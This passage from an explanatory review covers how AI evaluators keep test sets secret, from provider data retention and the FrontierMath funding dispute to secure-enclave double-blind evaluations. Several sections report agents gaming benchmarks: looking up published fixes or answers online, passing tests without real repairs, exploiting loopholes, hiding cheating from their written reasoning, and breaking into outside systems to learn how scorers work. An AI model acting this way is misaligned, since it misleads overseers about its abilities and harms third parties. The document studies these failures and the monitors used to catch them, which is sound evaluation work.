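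The table of roles omits the company that runs the language model, yet that company may receive every locked prompt. When the office agent uses a hosted model, the custodian's software sends the instructions, tool descriptions and task to the company's servers through an API, the interface through which programs use the model. When the agent reads an email or a ledger entry, the software sends that too, so that the model can decide on the next step. By the end of the run, the company has received everything the agent read and wrote. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school-leaving exams, whose candidates remember little of the paper. A model company can log every input, and the text may later enter its training data by accident.

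A publisher can keep the answer key private throughout, but how much that helps depends on the test. Vintar and colleagues list "public without labels" as one way to release a dataset, in which anyone may read the questions but only the publisher has the answers. This protects a research-level mathematics problem fairly well, since few people could work out the answer. It protects a disclosure scenario less, because anyone who reads the log can see the double payment.

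If the grader is a hosted model, its provider also receives the key. In AgentRedBench, Dingeto and Leeney's test of planted text, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the attacks and judges whether they succeeded, so the software sends it each scenario's success criteria. Anthropic's servers therefore receive the closed scenarios even when the agent under test comes from another company.

An evaluator can avoid this exposure by running open models on its own hardware. For hosted models, the usual protection is a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the model company promises not to keep the inputs. This removes the most likely way for scenarios to enter the training data, which is someone reusing a stored log. It also gives the evaluator a legal claim if the company breaks the agreement. But the evaluator can't check that the company has deleted anything, so it has to trust the company's honesty and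 competence. Secure enclaves could reduce the need for trust by making it possible to run a test on a model without either owner seeing the other's material.

Not every company will sign. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it introduced a rule allowing it to keep all traffic for 30 days to detect misuse and cyberattacks, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests on those terms and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. ARC Prize's refusal was reasonable because its tasks are hard to replace, even though Anthropic had a safety reason for the rule and keeping data is not the same as training on it. After customers complained, Anthropic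 introduced an alternative that it described as being as private as zero retention.

### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The third consists of small interactive games. ARC Prize divides its tasks by how widely it shares them.

| Set | Who receives the tasks | Use |
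|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and development |
| Semi-private | Companies whose hosted models ARC Prize tests | The verified leaderboard |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | Final ranking in the prize competition |

ARC Prize calls this set "semi-private" because tasks sent to outside servers may leak over time. It requires zero-retention agreements for the set and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It turns off web search during tests because a search query could leak part of a task. Donors, which include AI companies, get no special access to the unpublished tasks. ARC Prize also tells model companies not to use its tests as a development tool.

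In the 2025 competition, contestants could follow their semi-private scores on a live leaderboard, but ARC Prize (2025) planned to use the private set only once, after entries closed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each of these sets had 120 tasks, and that between two and ten members of the public had attempted each task beforehand, to check that people could solve it. Strangers had therefore seen even the private tasks. This exposure carries less risk than a logged API call, because a person who solved a few puzzles in a session is unlikely to reproduce them later.

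ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Models can overfit to the public tasks more easily, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between the scores as a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. That reasoning works only if the public scores are higher. In ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap. The gap also closes as models approach a perfect score on both sets, whether or not anything has leaked.

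Outside researchers seeking a place on the verified leaderboard must pass a similar comparison. For ARC-AGI-2, their public and semi-private scores must be within three percentage points of each other. With 120 independent tasks, the standard error of a 50% score is about 4.6 points, so an honest entry could easily fail by chance. The limit for ARC-AGI-3 is 15 points, which would let through a system that had gained ten points from overfitting.

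ARC Prize also reads these entries' code before running them, to make sure the code doesn't log tasks or send them to an unknown service. Any custodian who runs other people's software needs this check, because a program that can read the scenarios and reach the internet can send them to its author.

### AgentRedBench's request procedure

Dingeto and Leeney publish AgentRedBench's software and the descriptions of its simulated office products, but not its scenarios. A developer who wants a score has to send a request to the maintainers, which contains

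- the system to be tested, either as a packaged filter against planted text or as the name and settings of a hosted model;
- the version of the benchmark;
- details about the submitter, for the archive;
- a choice of whether to receive a verdict for each scenario.

The maintainers review the request and run the test on their own computers, which takes days. They return the overall rate of successful attacks, the rates for each product family and attack type, figures on how well the agent did its ordinary tasks, and the version number. Submitters who asked for verdicts also receive a label for each scenario (success, partial or fail), without the judge's reasons. Submitters never receive the scenarios, the attack texts or the transcripts.

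The maintainers never return individual verdicts for a hidden slice of roughly 20% of the closed scenarios, even to submitters who asked for them. If a team uses the other verdicts to tune its filter over several requests, its results should improve less on the hidden slice than on the other closed scenarios. At each major version, the hidden scenarios join the ordinary closed set and new ones replace them.

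The hidden slice can reveal only severe overfitting. If the closed set is the 215 scenarios in the published results, the slice has about 43. At a success rate of 50%, the difference between the success rates on the slice and on the other 172 scenarios has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, so a gap of up to about 17 points could be due to chance.

Breakdowns can also reveal individual verdicts. One product family consists of a single personnel system with 12 scenarios, of which two or three would be hidden. Suppose two are hidden and the family's success rate covers all 12. If the rate shows that seven attacks succeeded, and the submitter can see seven successes among the ten visible verdicts, then both hidden attacks must have failed. The harm is small because the submitter doesn't know what the hidden scenarios contain. Still, a custodian who wants to withhold verdicts should publish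 breakdowns only for large groups or exclude the hidden scenarios from them.

Hosted models create a more serious gap. If the submitter also runs the model, its servers receive the prompts and attack texts during the test, whatever the maintainers leave out of the results. Dingeto and Leeney also print one closed scenario in full in their paper and explain that many attacks share features, such as a particular invented web domain. A developer could raise a filter's score just by blocking that domain.

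Each team may have three named entries on the leaderboard at a time. Withdrawn entries disappear from public view, but the maintainers keep the records. A team could therefore test ten versions and show only its best three. Readers would need to know how many versions the team had tested, as with Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena.

Dingeto and Leeney also give two accounts of what happens to old scenarios. In one, new versions will add scenarios but never remove or change any, while in the other, a major version can retire scenarios and a minor correction can fix errors in the data. The second policy is more practical, since some scenarios will turn out to be faulty, but maintainers must then archive every old version to keep past results traceable.

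### AgentFairBench's private split

AgentFairBench tests whether agents treat people differently based on their names when they screen job applicants, recommend loans or assess patients. Morla and colleagues publish one part for development and keep another part private. Submitters run the public part themselves and send in the stored decisions. Anyone can recalculate the score from these decisions without running the model again. The leaderboard assigns each result to one of three levels.

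| Level | What the maintainers did | What a reader can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Ran the model on the private part | A score on profiles that the submitter did not have |
| Trace-only | Recalculated the score from the stored decisions and looked for signs of a leak | The arithmetic, but not resistance to tuning |
| Self-reported | Neither | The submitter's word that they followed the protocol |

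When Morla and colleagues published the paper, every row was self-reported, including their own, so the private part had not yet produced an independently verified result. Unlike many leaderboards, theirs labels the levels clearly so that readers don't mistake a recalculated score for a new test.

The public list for outside auditors includes the private part's size, its mix of domains and difficulty levels, the rules for constructing it, and hashes that would reveal a replaced item.

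Morla and colleagues claim that this list lets a third party confirm the mix of items, but the hashes show only that the maintainers haven't changed their description. Someone has to read the items to check that the description was correct. One practitioner from each field did rate every profile, and they agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. In the office-agent example, the company could publish a similar list and let the auditor compare a random sample of the hashed scenarios with their descriptions.

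### FrontierMath and OpenAI

OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to it that other people didn't know about. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems. More than 60 mathematicians had written them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many people assumed that no AI company could read the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%.

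OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, though the details of the arrangement came out in stages. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

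| When | What Epoch AI disclosed |
|---|---|
| While the mathematicians were writing | It told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one |
| November 2024 | It announced the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | It thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the paper, but did not mention access |
| January 2025 | It confirmed OpenAI's access after a public complaint, then explained the ownership and the holdout |

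The complaint, made in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, was mainly that contributors couldn't make an informed decision about whether to take part. Some may have thought they were helping to warn the public about dangerous capabilities, when they were also giving one company a better way to measure progress in its own research.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied on the forum that the organisation had made a mistake. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. Epoch AI later added that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had asked OpenAI for permission to say more before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 launch.

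Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out". OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing makes this plausible, since work on the problems apparently began only around September 2024. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

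But a ban on training does not prevent other kinds of contamination. Several commenters noted that a company with the problems and answers can score dozens of small experimental models and keep the changes that help, without training on any of the problems. If Epoch AI had kept the answers and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have received far less feedback. Commenters also asked for a written agreement. One doubted that it would help much, since nobody outside could check it and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing. Another replied that breaking a written promise would at least carry a greater legal risk if an employee revealed it. Both points are sound and apply equally to zero-retention agreements.

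Epoch AI's statements about the holdout did not quite agree. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had not seen the set and that it allowed independent checks. At about the same time, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the organization was still developing the set and had not yet verified the 25% result, though he personally believed it was legitimate. The later clarification described a nearly finished set of 50 problems and said that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

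Because the problems are so difficult, OpenAI couldn't automatically score its experiments on them without the solutions. It could still pay mathematicians to solve some of them, or study how its models approached them. The set is also too small to expose a slightly inflated score, though it could expose a badly inflated one. A model that solved 25% of 50 problems would have a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 37%.

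Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can take that into account when they compare OpenAI's models with others, although they can't calculate how large an advantage the access gives.

Epoch AI set different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Anyone may pay for access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI commits to offering this access uniformly, with no exclusive rights. Buyers can test as many attempts as they like. This does little harm, although it would ruin an ordinary locked set, because the problems have no known solutions to leak and an answer that passes a sound check is a new mathematical result.

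## When the tested system can look up the answers, 2025 to 2026

Rules about which people and companies can access a test don't cover an agent that can browse the web or open files while taking it. Such an agent may find the answers even if no developer has seen them. A model can copy these answers without ever having trained on the test, so a search of its training data wouldn't reveal the copying.

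If the office agent can search the web for a supplier's bank details, and the company has published its development scenarios as examples, a search might return a page explaining that the test is about admitting mistakes. If the agent disclosed the double payment after reading that page, its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves at work.

### Finding the test on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, measured how often search agents find a test online. They tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three public benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. They logged the address of every page the agents retrieved, and counted a question as contaminated if one of the addresses belonged to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and contained the benchmark's name.

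By this measure, about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2–4% of GPQA attempts were contaminated. The official HLE and GPQA files on the site had restricted access, but other users had uploaded open copies, some without the canary string.

On HLE, one agent's accuracy was about 20 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. CAISI's *Background* repeats this figure as a fall in performance, without mentioning that it applies only to the contaminated questions. If the fall was 15 percentage points on the 3.4% of questions that were contaminated, the overall score would fall by only about half a point.

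That half point covers only one website and one way of naming files. Another experiment used an imperfect date filter to limit the agents to pages published before each benchmark came out. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, so later pages had helped, and some of these may have been copies or discussions of the questions. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the rates also depend on the search tool.

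In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the retrieved text for answers, because a page's address doesn't show whether the agent found one there. They used six sets of medical questions and mainly tested Alibaba's agent Tongyi Deep Research. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right. On four of the six sets, the agent was more accurate when its search returned a suspicious address, but on the other two it was less accurate. Harder questions probably lead to longer searches, which return more pages of every kind.

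The headline figure, that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, is less secure. It seems to come from 149 HLE questions, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% where no suspicious web address turned up. Attributing that 4-point difference to contamination assumes that the questions with and without suspicious addresses were equally hard. The agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying could explain at most about 2 points of the difference, unless the check missed some cases.

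Frequent leaks can also have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam. But it scored 97% without web search, which left very little room for improvement, and 99% with it.

### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

CAISI searched the records of its own agent evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. The definition depends on the evaluator's intent, so a model can cheat without breaking a written rule.

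| Benchmark | Task | What agents did | Runs passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string in a hacking puzzle | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in real software | Read a later version with the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in real software | Satisfied the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a known weakness in a program | Caused the required effect without using that weakness | 4.8% |

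People confirmed every successful case, but the search may have missed others, so these rates are lower bounds. The rates are averages over models that behaved differently. For example, all five passes in the third row came from OpenAI's o4-mini, adding about one percentage point to its score on 498 tasks and nothing to the scores of the four other models. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks, so repairing those tasks should help a lot. CAISI had also accidentally left one Cybench answer in a configuration file, where agents found it.

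Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later counted attempts in its own cyber tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. These rates can't be compared with CAISI's, which count only successes. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

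Evaluators have to look at what the agent did, because asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

Reading a few transcripts at random will usually miss rare cheating. At Cybench's rate of 0.3%, a sample of 40 has an 89% chance of containing no cases. An evaluator would need to read about 1,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

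CAISI therefore used language models for the first reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how.

1. Three reviewer models receive the whole transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count.
2. Each reviewer reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages.
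3. The software averages the reviewers' scores, and CAISI counts a case if the average confidence is at least 5.
4. People check the cases in which cheating seems to have produced a pass.

CAISI began with deliberately oversensitive reviewers, because people can dismiss a false alarm but never see a case the reviewers missed. It then used the corrections and the cases on which reviewers disagreed to improve the instructions. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already found by hand. The test gives some idea of how much the monitor misses, but not of how well it would recognise a new kind of cheating.

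An unusual score can also reveal a leak. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a training run that gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend, with no matching gain on other benchmarks. The model had found a fault in the task files. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks the company used were vulnerable, through either leftover version history or web searches. Poolside repaired its copies, offered the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers and reran its tests.

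### From 87% to 73%

Cursor, which makes a code editor, found a much larger effect with newer models. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor that, without knowing which runs had passed, read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the version history and blocked access to most of the web, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

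The 63% figure overstates the inflation. It corresponds to about 55% of all tasks, but closing the leaks lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking anything up. Some of the 14 points may not reflect cheating either, because the closed environment also removed ordinary documentation, and without the published repair even a capable model may fail the broken tasks that OpenAI's audit found.

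Comparisons between models changed more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 beat the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment (both at their highest effort setting). Closing the environment cut that lead by more than half, to 6.0 points.

Cursor has a commercial reason to criticise public benchmarks, since Jain recommends private ones and names Cursor's own as an example. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the result more credible. The size of the effect also depends on the instructions, as agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

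### Closing the routes

Most defences take away something that an agent would have in real use.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Looking up answers | The agent can't install software or read documentation |
| A list of allowed sites | Most lookups | The evaluator has to foresee every legitimate need |
| Removing version history and leftover solutions | Finding the answer in the working files | Programmers normally use the history |
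| Scoring outside the agent's environment | Reading the key or changing the grader | Little realism, but more engineering work |
| Extra tests that the agent can't see | Answers fitted to the visible tests | A hidden test may demand something that the task never mentioned |
| Clear task rules | Confusion about what is allowed | Rules that are too strict forbid normal work |

Before restricting internet access, CAISI looked at what agents had used it for. They had mostly installed software, and in cyber tasks they had also read documentation and used a public database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, while cyber tests allow software installation and certain approved sites. This is a sensible compromise as long as none of the approved sites contains the answers. Valyu's research agent, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed,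 found no leaked answers in 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

Wang and colleagues recommend letting all agents search the same closed collection of documents. Chen et al. (2026) point out that the difficulty of a test on the live web can change as pages appear and disappear, so a closed collection would also make scores easier to compare over time. But an agent that does well at searching a small, orderly collection may do worse on the real web.

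Some tasks need web access. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) asks agents whether a known weakness in a software component affects a particular project that uses it. Agents may search the web because security analysts look up such weaknesses online. Shi and colleagues removed the version history and kept the expert labels outside the agent's environment. No tests run during scoring, so an agent has none to tamper with. Web access posed little risk because experts had written the labels for this benchmark and nobody had published them.

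Shi and colleagues' claim that their environment leaves "no path to the answer" is too strong for an agent with web access. They checked the public discussions behind the cases and found no meaningful evidence of a leak, but their paper links to a public repository for the code and data. If the labels are there, a later agent could look them up.

Scoring is harder to keep separate from the agent when the grader has to run the agent's program. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming projects, runs that program under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score. Some of its tasks come with public test suites, so the grader also uses altered versions of those tests, with outputs the agent has never seen. The developers tried to cheat the graders before using them.

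Forgotten permissions can still expose the answers to the tested system. *SlackBench* (2026) reports that agents were given an access token for a private repository that also held the reference answers, and in rare cases they fetched them. Before the final run, the custodian in the office-agent example should list every account and token the agent has and check what each one gives access to.

CAISI's earlier task rules were too loose for Cybench, where they never told models not to look up solutions. They were too strict for CVE-Bench, where they forbade models to look up any additional information, even though human researchers routinely read a program's source code. The new rules let models read the source code, ban published analyses of the weakness and require the agent to use that weakness. Evaluators also have to enforce such rules, or models that obey them will score lower than models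 that don't. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if violations are rare and automatically counting those runs as failures if violations are common. The company should choose between these in its analysis plan, because discarding runs changes which scenarios count.

Rules can also distort a disclosure test, because an agent told not to look for the answer key learns that it is being tested and may then report its mistakes more carefully than usual. The company should rely on technical barriers instead of rules in these tests.

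Open internet access can also harm outsiders. AISI allows it in some cyber tests, with some safety filters off, to see what models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the same month, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

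Evaluators who publish a score need to describe these restrictions alongside it, because two scores on the same benchmark may come from tests with different leaks. CAISI allowed internet access when it ran SWE-bench Verified, and learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run it offline. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that official copies of SWE-Bench Pro may still lack the paper's repairs, and that stronger models may get around those repairs.

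### Giving the reviewers the answers

The intended solutions help CAISI's reviewer models avoid false alarms, but they also make the review system another holder of the answer key.

In the office-agent example, using three reviewers for each of the 400 locked scenarios would take 1,200 requests, each containing a prompt, a transcript and a key. If each reviewer ran on a different company's servers, all three companies would receive the whole locked set. The reviewers' explanations would probably quote the keys, so the custodian would have to lock the explanation files too.

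An open model run on the custodian's own machine avoids this exposure but may be a weaker reviewer. The custodian could instead withhold the keys and use a model from the company that hosts the agent. That company has already received the prompts and the agent's actions, so the review would reveal little more to it. However, the model would be checking its own company's product. A person with the keys could then examine whatever the model flagged.

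Before opening the locked set, the company can measure how much withholding the keys weakens the reviewers' ability to detect cheating. It instructs an agent to cheat in some development scenarios, mixes those transcripts with honest ones, and has the reviewers read them all twice, once with the keys and once without. If the reviewers catch nearly as much cheating without the keys, with few extra false alarms, they don't need the keys to the locked set.

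## Whether a sealed test can be trusted, 2025 to 2026

Only the custodian can judge the quality of a locked set that no one else may see. A reader told that the office agent disclosed its mistakes in 70% of 400 locked scenarios can't check whether the answer keys are right, whether the incidents resemble real office mistakes, or whether the custodian dropped scenarios the agent handled badly.

The custodian may also have a commercial interest in the results. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that runs a private test and sells services to the developers it ranks could shape the test to suit its clients. One of their examples is Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models on unpublished questions in its SEAL leaderboards. Its clients could gain an advantage without any leak if the training tasks and test questions follow similar patterns, much as if they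 came from one source family. Truong and colleagues describe this overlap as a possibility and don't measure it. The FrontierMath dispute showed that outsiders may learn about a custodian's ties to a developer only after a record score.

### Private content and a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private while publishing its design. They base this on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs the exam, keeps current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades for different groups of students. A sceptical university can use those studies to judge the exam without seeing the questions.

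The company in the example could publish a similar study. It would collect mistakes that several versions of the agent made in real work, measure how often each version disclosed them, and compare those rates with the versions' scores on the locked scenarios. If the versions with higher scores also disclosed more at work, outsiders would have a reason to trust the test. Mistakes that the agent did not disclose would be hard to find.

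A public design also lets outsiders rebuild the test. Another group could collect its own incident reports, turn them into scenarios by the published rules and run the same agents. The scores would probably differ, because a test's difficulty is hard to reproduce, as the rebuilt ImageNet test showed. But a very different ranking would be reason to check for a leak or a fault in one of the tests.

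Economic theory offers another argument for secrecy. In one model that Truong and colleagues cite, an employer announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting a worker's performance. A worker who dislikes risk then puts effort into everything that might count. The company could likewise announce that it will wait until after the freeze to draw the types of mistake that count towards the score, such as those involving payments or deletions. Such results depend heavily on their assumptions, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can work better if developers respond to a known test by really improving their systems.

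Critics of secrecy argue that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favours people with privileged access. Publishing the test's design does not fully answer them, because the design describes the intended test and can't reveal errors in the answer key, as FrontierMath's faulty problems showed.

Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent about the scoring rule. They would keep it private because developers can optimise for a known rule, but elsewhere in the paper they call for publishing how scores are derived.

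### Secrets on both sides

The company that hosts the model receives every prompt during a normal test, and publishing the design does not prevent this. The evaluator could avoid it by running the model on its own computers, but the company would then have to hand over weights that were very expensive to produce.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this conflict a formal definition. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

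P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The evaluator's private information P_E can likewise overlap with the owner's requirements R_M. A mutual privacy problem exists if each side needs information that the other keeps private. The evaluator may need the weights or details of the training data. The owner seldom needs to read the scenarios, but it wants assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, which it can get most simply by watching the evaluator's requests.

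Evaluators usually have less bargaining power than developers, because external testing is mostly voluntary and a developer can walk away from terms it dislikes. They also can't easily confirm that the tested model is the one customers will use. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and changed how the engines ran. An AI company would not need such software, since it normally knows when its model is being tested. A unique identifier for each model version would help, and need not reveal anything about how the model works.

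A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each side only what it needs to know. A public body can take this role, as in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control.

Secrecy can also make a test less effective. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's reflections on an audit by ARC, now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could instead give evaluators more access and information, and that rediscovering a few things may be acceptable in exchange for independence.

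### How a double-blind evaluation works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model owner and an evaluator can use one to run a test without showing each other their material. This could reduce the need for an intermediary who sees everything.

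1. **Launch.** The two sides agree on the test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. Changing any layer changes its hash.
3. **Attestation.** The processor signs the hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer's certificates let anyone check the signature. Each side also sends a new random number for the signed report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
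4. **Comparison.** Each side compares the reported hashes with those of the software it expects. For this to mean much, outsiders must be able to build the same software from public source code and get identical hashes.
5. **Encrypted loading.** The signed report contains a temporary public key that the enclave generated. Both sides use it to open encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The owner sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the scenarios and scoring code.
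6. **Mutual approval.** Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs it only after both have approved.
7. **Release.** The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two had agreed on. When it shuts down, it destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

The code in step 6 may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, while a program checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can then be fairly sure that the hidden code won't send the scenarios anywhere, without learning how the model works.

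These protections can fail if the chip's secret numbers leak, which could let someone forge the signed report, or if a fault in any layer of software exposes the data. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the system would otherwise require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to collude.

The office agent's simulated mailbox, ledger and payment tool could run inside the enclave with the model, because none of them needs an outside connection. A test on the live web would be harder to run there, because a search query could leak part of a scenario. The custodian would also have to withhold the transcripts from the model's owner, because they repeat the scenarios. If the owner received a score after every run and kept changing the model, the enclave would not prevent adaptive reuse from inflating the scores.

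### The pilot with Gemini

An earlier trial involved no valuable secrets. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test with staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. Trask and colleagues identify the model as GPT-2 and report that it received five rows of a biology dataset. The evaluators could see the model's architecture, which many companies would want to hide.

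*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, so no model had ever processed them. The people who supplied them had signed strict confidentiality agreements.

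The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own unreleased prompts, which concerned harmful content in Singapore.

An ordinary test through Google's servers would have exposed the AILuminate prompts to the company. The enclave test has now used them, but MLCommons may be able to reuse them if the enclave kept them from Google. Trask and colleagues report neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can work from start to finish, but not that Gemini is safe.

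It is weaker evidence that Google could not have seen the prompts, because Google had several roles in the test.

| Role | Who had it | What the evaluator had to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code that runs the model | Google | That the parts nobody could inspect did not copy the prompts |
| Providing the cloud computer | Google | That it did not collude with the chip makers |
| Signing and checking the attestation report | Google | That the report was genuine |
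| Making the processor and graphics chip | Intel and NVIDIA | That the chips' secrets had not leaked |

The first row departs from the planned procedure. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Trask and colleagues told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

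The comparison of hashes was also incomplete. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have checked the process that builds it. But each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider can't reproduce it exactly. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means others have to trust Google more.

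Isaac and colleagues therefore go too far when they write without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Nothing suggests that Google saw them, and the test gave AVERI more protection than an ordinary promise not to store them. But part of that protection depended on Google's good faith. A test on another company's cloud, with an independent service checking the attestation, would be more convincing.

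Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, for which they cite an overhead of less than 5%. They hope that standard procedures will eventually make the checks as routine as the lock icon in a web browser. The pilot used a machine with a single graphics chip, but the largest models will need many connected machines.

An enclave protects the secrecy of scenarios but does not improve their quality, so a wrong answer key stays wrong. It also does not settle whether the public should believe the evaluator. Readers of a score still have to trust AVERI's judgments, as well as the company's custodian. If the software inside the enclave also recorded hashes of the weights and scenarios, the custodian could publish the signed record, and outsiders could compare it with the hashes from the freeze. The record would not show them other runs that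 the custodian left out.

### Whether private tests stay useful longer

Evaluators accept these drawbacks partly because they expect a private test to stay useful longer than a public one. Akhtar and colleagues found that private and public benchmarks differed little in saturation, and concluded that privacy alone doesn't prevent it. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

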